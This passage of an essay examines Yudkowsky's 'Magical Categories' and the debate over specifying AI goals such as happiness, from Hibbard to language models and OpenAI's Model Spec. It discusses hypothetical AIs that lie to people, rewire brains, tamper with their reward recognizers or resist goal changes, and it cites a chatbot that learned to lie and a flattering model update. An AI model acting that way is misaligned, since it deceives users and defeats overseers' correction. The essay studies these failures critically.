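Whether something counts as a smile also depends on why we are asking. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, but someone choosing what a superintelligence should fill the world with would not want paint to count. Yudkowsky concludes that people use their other values to decide what counts as a smile, mostly without noticing. Expecting a simple word to convey all this to a machine is a mistake he calls the fallacy of magical categories.

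The counting argument correctly shows that labels alone can't settle a concept. But the huge number of concepts that fit the labels doesn't show that a learner will probably settle on a bad one, because no practical learner picks among them at random. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, as Yudkowsky himself says, and in 2008 nobody knew how closely the bias of a large learning system would match that of people.

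### Telling things apart and classifying them

In his 2006 reply, Hibbard objected that the smiley example was absurd because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference. He expected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions more accurately than people do.

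Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, since it only has to check whether the pixels differ. But classifying them requires deciding which differences count, and nothing in a picture marks it as a positive example. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story. If the army had wanted a weather detector, and the network had learned to detect tanks from the same photos and labels, people would have called that stupid instead. More computing power would not have helped. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky wrote that a galaxy-sized network could have produced exactly the same result.

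Hibbard's 2001 design shows how both of his supposedly contradictory assumptions could hold. Engineers hard-wire the recognizer that defines happiness, so it would stay the same even if the planner became superintelligent. The planner might correctly predict that people would call the recognizer's output a mistake, but it would have no reason to correct it.

By 2006, however, Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper, which Yudkowsky quotes in that earlier email, he proposed two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognizes. The second learns how to behave, and is reinforced by happiness as the first set defines it. The definition of happiness can therefore keep changing as the world does. If the AI comes across a molecular smiley, people can tell it that this is not happiness.

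Yudkowsky argued that if the AI could mistake a smiley for happiness, it could also mistake something else for agreement, such as tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories*, he imagines the AI mass-producing whatever it puts in the same category as programmers who say yes, and having these things say yes to hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

This dismissal is too quick, because while people still control the AI, their corrections would teach it about cases that the first examples left out. The 2001 design could not learn this way. But the revision is circular, because the recognizer decides who counts as human, and those people then judge the recognizer. If it ever counts the speakers as people, they will confirm the mistake. The processes that learn behaviour would also get more reward if the recognizer became easier to satisfy, which gives them an incentive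 to interfere with it.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger version, in which the AI recognizes emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning how. Yudkowsky answered that "accurately" made the right classification sound like a feature of the data. He preferred to say that the AI must classify the same way humans do, which leaves open how to achieve this.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, discussed the question with Yudkowsky in the comments on *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky agreed that deep abstractions are important but denied that each thing has a single correct one. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. As a harder case than the smiley, he offered the smile of someone who has had half their face burned off. A superintelligence would know that this smile is unusual, but that doesn't settle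 whether it should count. He added that if a superintelligence can tell smiles from happiness, this works against Hibbard's plan, because an AI reinforced by smiles will keep pursuing smiles.

### Understanding and caring

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, found Hibbard's objection reasonable and developed it. He thinks the disaster scenarios depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI can't consider that its reasoning has failed, even when people protest that its conclusion is plainly wrong. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its knowledge can change and that its design may contain errors. He thinks the contradiction between this knowledge and the doctrine would lead the AI to redesign itself.

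Loosemore also criticizes Yudkowsky's 2011 example of an AI that must maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code, and so might rewire their brains to make them approve. He asks why an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking. The answer depends on the form of the instruction. If the AI is told to maximize a satisfaction score, rewiring the programmers raises the score. If it must get permission before it does anything, it would have to ask before rewiring them, and they would refuse.

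His general charge of contradiction is weaker, because doubting one's beliefs is different from doubting one's goals. Given proof that its programmers meant something else, an AI would see an error only if it wanted to do what they meant. Similarly, people don't suddenly object to contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure for reproduction. Yudkowsky's institute made this comparison in a technical agenda, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023).

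Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reached a conclusion similar to Loosemore's by a different argument. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Davis argued that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom's superintelligence is an expert at manipulating people, which it could hardly be without knowing what they consider moral. Davis suggested choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't change their preferences, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

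The dead never considered molecular smileys, so the AI would have to work out what they would have thought of them. But Davis wanted only a minimum standard that rules out exterminating or enslaving people, and borderline cases matter much less for that purpose. The harder part is his next claim, that if an AI can understand human morality, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting the AI to follow it.

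Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had addressed that step in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In a passage that Barnett quotes, he points out that programmers must write the AI's goals while their own understanding of human values is poor. The AI keeps pursuing those goals long after it understands human values fully. Telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't help, because programmers have to write that instruction in code too.

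Bensinger's argument depends on an AI learning what people value only when it is too powerful to correct, which is too late for the knowledge to shape its goals. If it learns this earlier, developers might be able to use the knowledge in training, and Davis's step looks more reasonable.

### What language models have changed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant, although it was nowhere near able to take over the world. Yudkowsky had expected the abilities to understand people and to take over the world to arrive in a different order. Barnett cites a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky endorsed the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since said that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted language ability like GPT-4's so early.

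Barnett's claim is about what the institute called value identification, which means having a function that developers can consult to find out how good an outcome is. He doesn't accuse the institute of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. But an AI that understood those values might still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett considers its judgement close to an average person's. He expected later models to do better. He concludes that this part of the problem was easier than the institute had suggested, while the problem of making an AI care about human values remained.

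Sixteen years after *Magical Categories*, a commenter went further and wrote that the "simple little words" Yudkowsky had mocked now work. Yudkowsky had asked sarcastically why nobody programmed a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks trained on chess games can now play chess. The commenter also asked a language model about the molecular smiley, which it answered correctly. The chess comparison shows that Yudkowsky underestimated what networks could learn from examples. It has limits, though, because the rules of chess define winning exactly and a bad player soon loses, while no such test exists for happiness.

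Yudkowsky replied in May 2024, in a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older post about a device that grants wishes too literally. He denied that he had ever expected superintelligences to have difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the complexity of those values matters because it affects what people must get a superintelligence to want.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An AI might represent the human concept of happiness without acting on it. Or it might act on the concept in ordinary situations but depart from it when searching very hard for the best possible outcome.

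In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant that developers must convey the boundaries of a category such as "good", and that no training data from the AI's childhood can mark them out fully. This is mainly a claim about getting an AI to act on the right concept, though it also implies that a young AI couldn't learn the concept from labelled examples. The claim is consistent with a mature superintelligence understanding people, and his answer to Legg assumes that it would, so "it will know but not care" is a fair summary of what he believed about superintelligence. But the summary leaves out one of his reasons, that examples could not communicate what to care about, and language models are relevant to that reason.

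The evidence favours Yudkowsky's critics on whether an AI can represent the concept. Language models learn mostly by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. By the time they are trained on labels or ratings, they already have something close to the human concept, and the labels only need to pick it out. In the four-pixel example, this would be like ruling out most of the 64 remaining concepts before the lesson starts. Yudkowsky said that a solution would have to go beyond learning from human-labelled data, and training on ordinary text arguably does. But the models have learned how people judge things now, which is less than he wanted from coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for an AI guided by what people would want if they knew more.

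It is less clear whether training makes a model act on the concept. A correct answer about smileys proves little, because an AI that only wanted good ratings would give the same answer. A model's actions are better evidence. A year later, Barnett wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, without the literalism of the old thought experiments. But a chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to lie about bookings, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed that training on ratings can move a model away from what its users need, even when the model can explain what flattery is.

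Yudkowsky and Soares now accept that an AI might have humanlike concepts and that these might affect its drives. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they reply that a jumble of such concepts would not add up to a good set of drives, and that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and how much it should worry people depends on how closely an AI's drives have to match the right ones.

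Strong optimization makes small mismatches matter more. Suppose a recognizer of happiness is wrong about one object in a million. Engineers who test it on 10,000 random objects have only about a 1% chance of seeing a mistake. An AI that searches 100 million possible designs for the one that passes the recognizer and takes the fewest resources to make will come across about 100 mistakes. If any of these mistaken designs takes fewer resources than a happy person, the AI will always choose it over a happy person.

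Image recognition offers a small-scale comparison. Researchers can slightly change a picture so that a model misclassifies it but a person would not. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that image models can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar images, and suggests that AIs with somewhat alien motives might be too. Its author still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop an AI smarter than humans from seeking power.

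The comparison with image models is encouraging for ordinary use, where nobody is looking for the model's mistakes. It is much less encouraging for the AI in Yudkowsky's essay, which would find those mistakes while searching for whatever scores highest. Current language models don't obviously work that way, since they learn habits of response and needn't be maximizing any score when they answer, so their good behaviour is only weak evidence about a system that does maximize a score.

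## Problem three: what is lost if only happiness counts

In his third argument, Yudkowsky sets aside the second and supposes that the designers have somehow given their AI exactly the human concept of happiness, and that it fills the world with real happiness. He still wouldn't switch it on. He calls a superintelligence that optimizes human happiness and nothing else the Maximum Fun Device. It might lie to people to keep them happy, or rewire their brains so that they could never feel anything else. It might even kill everyone and create other sentient beings who have no philosophical objection to constant happiness. The dead are not unhappy, and nothing in the reasoning from smiles to a good machine treats death as bad.

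Yudkowsky doubted that anyone careless enough to choose such a goal would get this far. Four years earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he had written that an AI trained on pictures of smiling people would fill the solar system with molecular smiley faces rather than keep everyone happy against their will. The third argument still matters because it concerns the goal rather than the engineering. If happiness is the wrong thing to maximize, even an AI that understands happiness perfectly will do the wrong thing.

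### The lost colony ship

Happiness is harder to argue against than most goals. Whatever bad outcome a critic describes, a defender can reply that people would be unhappy to see it happen, so the AI wouldn't do it. Yudkowsky therefore chose an example in which nobody sees the bad outcome.

Yudkowsky imagines a parent whose daughter has left on a one-way trip, at almost the speed of light, to colonize a distant supercluster of galaxies. The parent will probably never hear from her again, and is a little sad but proud of her. Then the ship hits something and everyone on board dies. If an AI learns of this, should it tell the parent? An AI that values only happiness has no reason to, because the news would cause grief and keeping quiet would sacrifice nothing the AI values. Yudkowsky adds that such an AI would choose even a great lie for a small gain in happiness.

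Yudkowsky compares the defense that happiness based on a false belief isn't true happiness to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy. In that fallacy, someone insists that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, on hearing of one who did, says that no *true* Scotsman would. The parent was truly happy the day before the accident, and nothing in the parent's brain has changed since. If that happiness is no longer real, then whether the parent is happy depends on the state of a ship light years away.

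The defender could accept this odd result, since some theories of well-being do make a good life depend on facts that the person never learns. But the definition would also have to exclude rewired brains and somehow include the times when sadness is the right response. Eventually "happiness" would cover everything good and nothing bad. The defender therefore faces a dilemma. If "happiness" means ordinary good feeling, the AI will sacrifice the truth for it. If it means whatever is good, the goal is safe, but the programmers still have to tell the AI what is good.

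Hibbard had already tried to find a middle position. In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, told him that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognize this as "long-term life satisfaction". He said they recognize it in people who are active and have love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation in their lives, and that the AI would recognize it the same way.

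Life satisfaction, at least as people now understand the term, rules out the permanently stimulated brain, and it is more specific than "good". But it doesn't solve the case of the parent, who is satisfied with life and wrong about the daughter. Hibbard also conceded in 2012 that an AI with this goal would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. And people seem to value his examples, love and meaningful work, for their own sake and not only as signs of satisfaction. He was open to the idea that the AI might need other motives too, but he saw concern for other people's happiness as the source of most moral behaviour.

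### Death and averages

Hibbard had also addressed death two years before the essay appeared. He told his critics to assume that the AI counts every dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. The AI would combine people's happiness by averaging or another method that doesn't reward simply changing the number of people. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it focuses on the people who need help.

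In the earlier example, three people had happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, and the third person's death raised the average. If that person stays in the calculation at 0, on a scale from 0 to 10, the average falls from 6 to 5.67. Yudkowsky's complaint that nothing marks death as bad therefore applies to the simple chain of reasoning but not to Hibbard's 2006 version.

That version still has a gap, because the AI could create new people. Suppose it kills all three and creates *N* replacements, each with a happiness of 10. The average is then 10*N*/(*N* + 3). Three replacements give 5, which is worse than before, but five give 6.25 and 300 give 9.9. Giving unhappiness extra weight means the AI needs more replacements, but no fixed weight removes the incentive. Hibbard closed this gap in his later design, which counts only people who exist now. Powell had told him in 2006 that no patch would be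 enough. The replacement problem doesn't prove this, but it shows how a patch can fix one failure and leave a similar one unfixed.

### Effects nobody tracks

The Maximum Fun Device could destroy the truth without aiming to. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Throughout their games, the number of pieces on white squares minus the number on black squares kept changing, but only because both players were moving pieces for other reasons. (One reader objected that chess players do care about this number, because it affects how useful their bishops are.) In the same way, an AI that steers the world towards happiness may remove human knowledge as a side effect.

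People avoid many such side effects because they notice something they dislike and change the plan. The AI would change its plan only if the side effect reduced happiness.

Yudkowsky's other example starts from Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots built to "guard men from harm" keep the human species in playpens. He imagines an AI that takes "men" literally and values only the happiness of males. Many men are happier when their wives, daughters and sisters are happy, so some women might do fairly well. But the AI would value the women's happiness only as a means to the men's, and only until it found a better one. Likewise, an AI that valued only happiness would value truth only as a means to happiness.

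A small calculation shows how a goal can help at first and then do harm. Let *h* be the amount of happiness in the world and *t* people's knowledge of the truth. Both use resources, and *h* + *t* can't exceed 10. People value both, with diminishing returns, so the true value of the world is √*h* + √*t*, but the AI counts only *h*.

| Stage | *h* | *t* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 3.41 |
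| The AI has used the spare resources | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| The AI has also taken the resources that supported truth | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The AI improves the world until the spare resources run out. After that, it can raise happiness only by reducing truth, and the world ends up worse than it started. An AI that sought only truth would end at *h* = 0 and *t* = 10, which is just as bad.

### The theorem on omitted values

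Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies this mechanism in general. In its model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* rises with each one. Each attribute has a minimum, and increasing any of them uses up limited resources. The AI receives a substitute utility function that rises with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and maximizes it within these limits.

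Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward its score, so the world would not have settled. But people may still gain overall. If the example above had started at *h* = 1 and *t* = 1, with a true value of 2, even the final world without truth would have been an improvement.

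The second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing any incomplete goal can drive utility arbitrarily low. For every level of utility *u*, the possible worlds that are at least that good must form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to a world that is impossible or worse than *u*. If this condition holds, then however low *u* is, optimization will bring utility down to *u* or below, or at least keep bringing it back there, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails too.

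In the example, truth can't fall below 0, so the final world can't be worth less than 3.16. Because of the condition about the minimum, the theorem predicts unlimited harm only where something people care about can become extremely bad and the AI's goal ignores it. The mathematics doesn't settle whether human values are like this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. One is an AI that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is hard to achieve because there are presumably many omitted attributes and nobody knows them all.

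The other is to let people change the AI's goal or stop it at regular intervals. If the AI might destroy things for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if it never wastes resources, people can keep giving it the goals that matter most at the time, and each step will improve the world. In the example, an extra unit of happiness is worth more than an extra unit of truth until *h* reaches 4, when people would tell the AI to pursue truth instead. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they change its goal. A superintelligence that pursues only happiness would have a reason to interfere, because a new goal would lead to less happiness.

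The theorem also assumes that the AI maximizes its goal. An AI that aimed only for *h* = 6 would stop at a value of 4.45, close to the maximum of 4.47. At *h* = 9 and *t* = 1 the value is still 4, and the world becomes worse than at the start only when *t* falls below about 0.07. Nearly all the harm comes from the last bit of optimization. This is a good reason to prefer AIs that don't maximize, but it doesn't make a single goal safe, because the designers have to choose the stopping point without knowing what they left out. An AI that keeps trying to become more certain of reaching its target could also go on using resources after reaching it.

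### Would universal bliss be so bad?

The model is based on the assumption that people value something besides happiness, which one commenter on the essay questioned. Yudkowsky had asked whether a universe of brains wired for maximum happiness was what humanity wanted, and the commenter replied, "Why not just bite the bullet and say yes?"

The reply draws on hedonism, a long philosophical tradition which holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Jeremy Bentham built his utilitarianism on this view. A hedonist can say that truth and freedom usually lead to pleasure, so people have learned to value them even when they don't. For the hedonist, the deceived parent has lost nothing and the AI has been kind.

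Yudkowsky relies on his readers to dislike the outcome, as many would, but he doesn't refute hedonism. Robert Nozick had the same aim in his 1974 thought experiment about a machine that gives its users any experience they like, and many people say they would refuse to plug in. Their answer is good evidence about what people want, though a hedonist can dismiss it as habit or fear of the unfamiliar.

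But deciding whether to build the Maximum Fun Device doesn't require settling whether hedonism is true. The device would permanently impose hedonism on everyone, including people who reject it. A hedonist with any doubts has reason to prefer an AI that could find out whether hedonism is right before acting on it.

### From lost values to fragile value

Yudkowsky went further in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he wrote that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits, in reliable detail, human morals and the standards by which people revise them. He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind has all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third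 makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience of them, though he said he didn't know whether such a mind is possible.

In a related post, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and thought that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

This is a much stronger claim than the one about the Maximum Fun Device. In the example with *h* and *t*, the world without truth keeps about 71% of the best possible value because the two goods are added together, so happiness partly makes up for the missing truth. If they are multiplied instead, so that the value is √(*h* × *t*), the best possible value is 5 and a world with no truth is worth 0 however happy it is. *Value is Fragile* claims that more than one human value works like this, though not all do. The boredom example is persuasive,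 but the post defends the general claim mostly by pointing to Yudkowsky's earlier writing.

Leaving a value out also loses more in this example than giving it too little weight. An AI that cared about truth half as much as people do, and so maximized √*h* + ½√*t*, would choose *h* = 8 and *t* = 2. This is worth 4.24 by the additive measure, or 95% of the best possible value, and 4 by the multiplicative one, or 80%. The fragility argument is therefore strongest against goals that omit a value, as happiness alone does.

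Robin Hanson, the economist who founded Overcoming Bias, replied that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. Another reader agreed that relentlessly optimizing an imprecise goal would produce a dull universe, but only if a single AI gained an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

The complexity of value is a separate thesis that no short description captures what people care about. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, among them happiness, truth, friendship and freedom. The list is long, and most of its items seem to have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from the others. *Complexity of value* acknowledges that nobody can firmly establish the thesis without first settling what makes something good. A hedonist would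 say that only happiness is valuable for its own sake and that the other items on Frankena's list are means to it. Value could also be complex without being fragile, if losing one item from a long list made things only slightly worse.

In 2011 Yudkowsky turned the argument into a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, which still cited Hibbard's 2001 column. The paper argues that Friendly AI is possible but that no simple design will achieve it. It argues that the AI should learn human values in detail, inherit them, and use them as the basis for further reflection.

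### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky did not propose longer lists of goals as the solution. In his 2004 paper, he imagined human psychology as a sum of separate drives, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃ up to perhaps *U*₂₄₅. Programmers who gave an AI ten commandments might manage to transfer rough copies of the first ten drives. The AI would then disregard *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅, and people would be safe from harm but without their liberty.

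He proposed instead that the AI work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He illustrated the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A obeys his request but doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known.

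Extending this to humanity means predicting how people's values would develop as they learned more and grew up together, and then acting where their wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. When the prediction became too uncertain, a young AI should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down. He meant the scheme only as a starting point. If people would prefer some other kind of AI, or none, on reflection, the system should replace itself or stop.

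This is fair to the hedonist, because the AI would give people universal bliss if, and only if, they would choose it when better informed. It also covers values that no programmer thought to list. But the AI must extrapolate correctly, which is a harder version of the problem of conveying a concept, and people's values might not converge. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the technical challenge might be too hard and that some of the problems might be impossible or ill-defined.

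In the comments on the 2008 essay, Hanson doubted that anyone could fix values for the future so firmly. He pointed out that nations, charities and parents all try to pass on their values, with limited success. Yudkowsky replied that parents can influence a child's brain only crudely, whereas a programmer sets every bit of an AI and could prove that its goals survive when it modifies itself. Hanson answered that this vision of "a provably friendly God to rule us all" relied on assumptions that many people doubted. One was probably that an AI's ability would jump suddenly once it could keep improving itself, as Yudkowsky described in his post *What I Think, If Not Why*.

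Hanson's comparison looks better now than it did then. Developers train large neural networks on examples and feedback, and nobody can prove what goals the result has, so the process is closer to bringing up a child than to proving a theorem. But his doubts apply to Yudkowsky's remedy, not his diagnosis. If people can't reliably set an AI's values, they can't reliably make happiness its only value either, and happiness alone would be a bad goal even if they could.

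### Several values instead of one

Current developers rely on more than one aim. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Models should be faithful to what humans intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, support human agency and show care. Happiness is not one of the five. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

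Five values would still be far too few for an AI that maximized them and ignored everything else. But OpenAI presents them as guidance for behaviour, and the foundation, faithfulness to human intent, directs the model to what people want. This makes it more like coherent extrapolated volition than ten commandments, although it relies on what people intend now, not what they would want if they knew more. Writing the values down also doesn't ensure that a model has them. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec.

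The colony ship would be a hard case for such a model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include telling the truth about what the model knows, which rules out telling the parent that the ship is safe. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which favours telling the parent what happened. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which might favour waiting for a better moment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argued that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.
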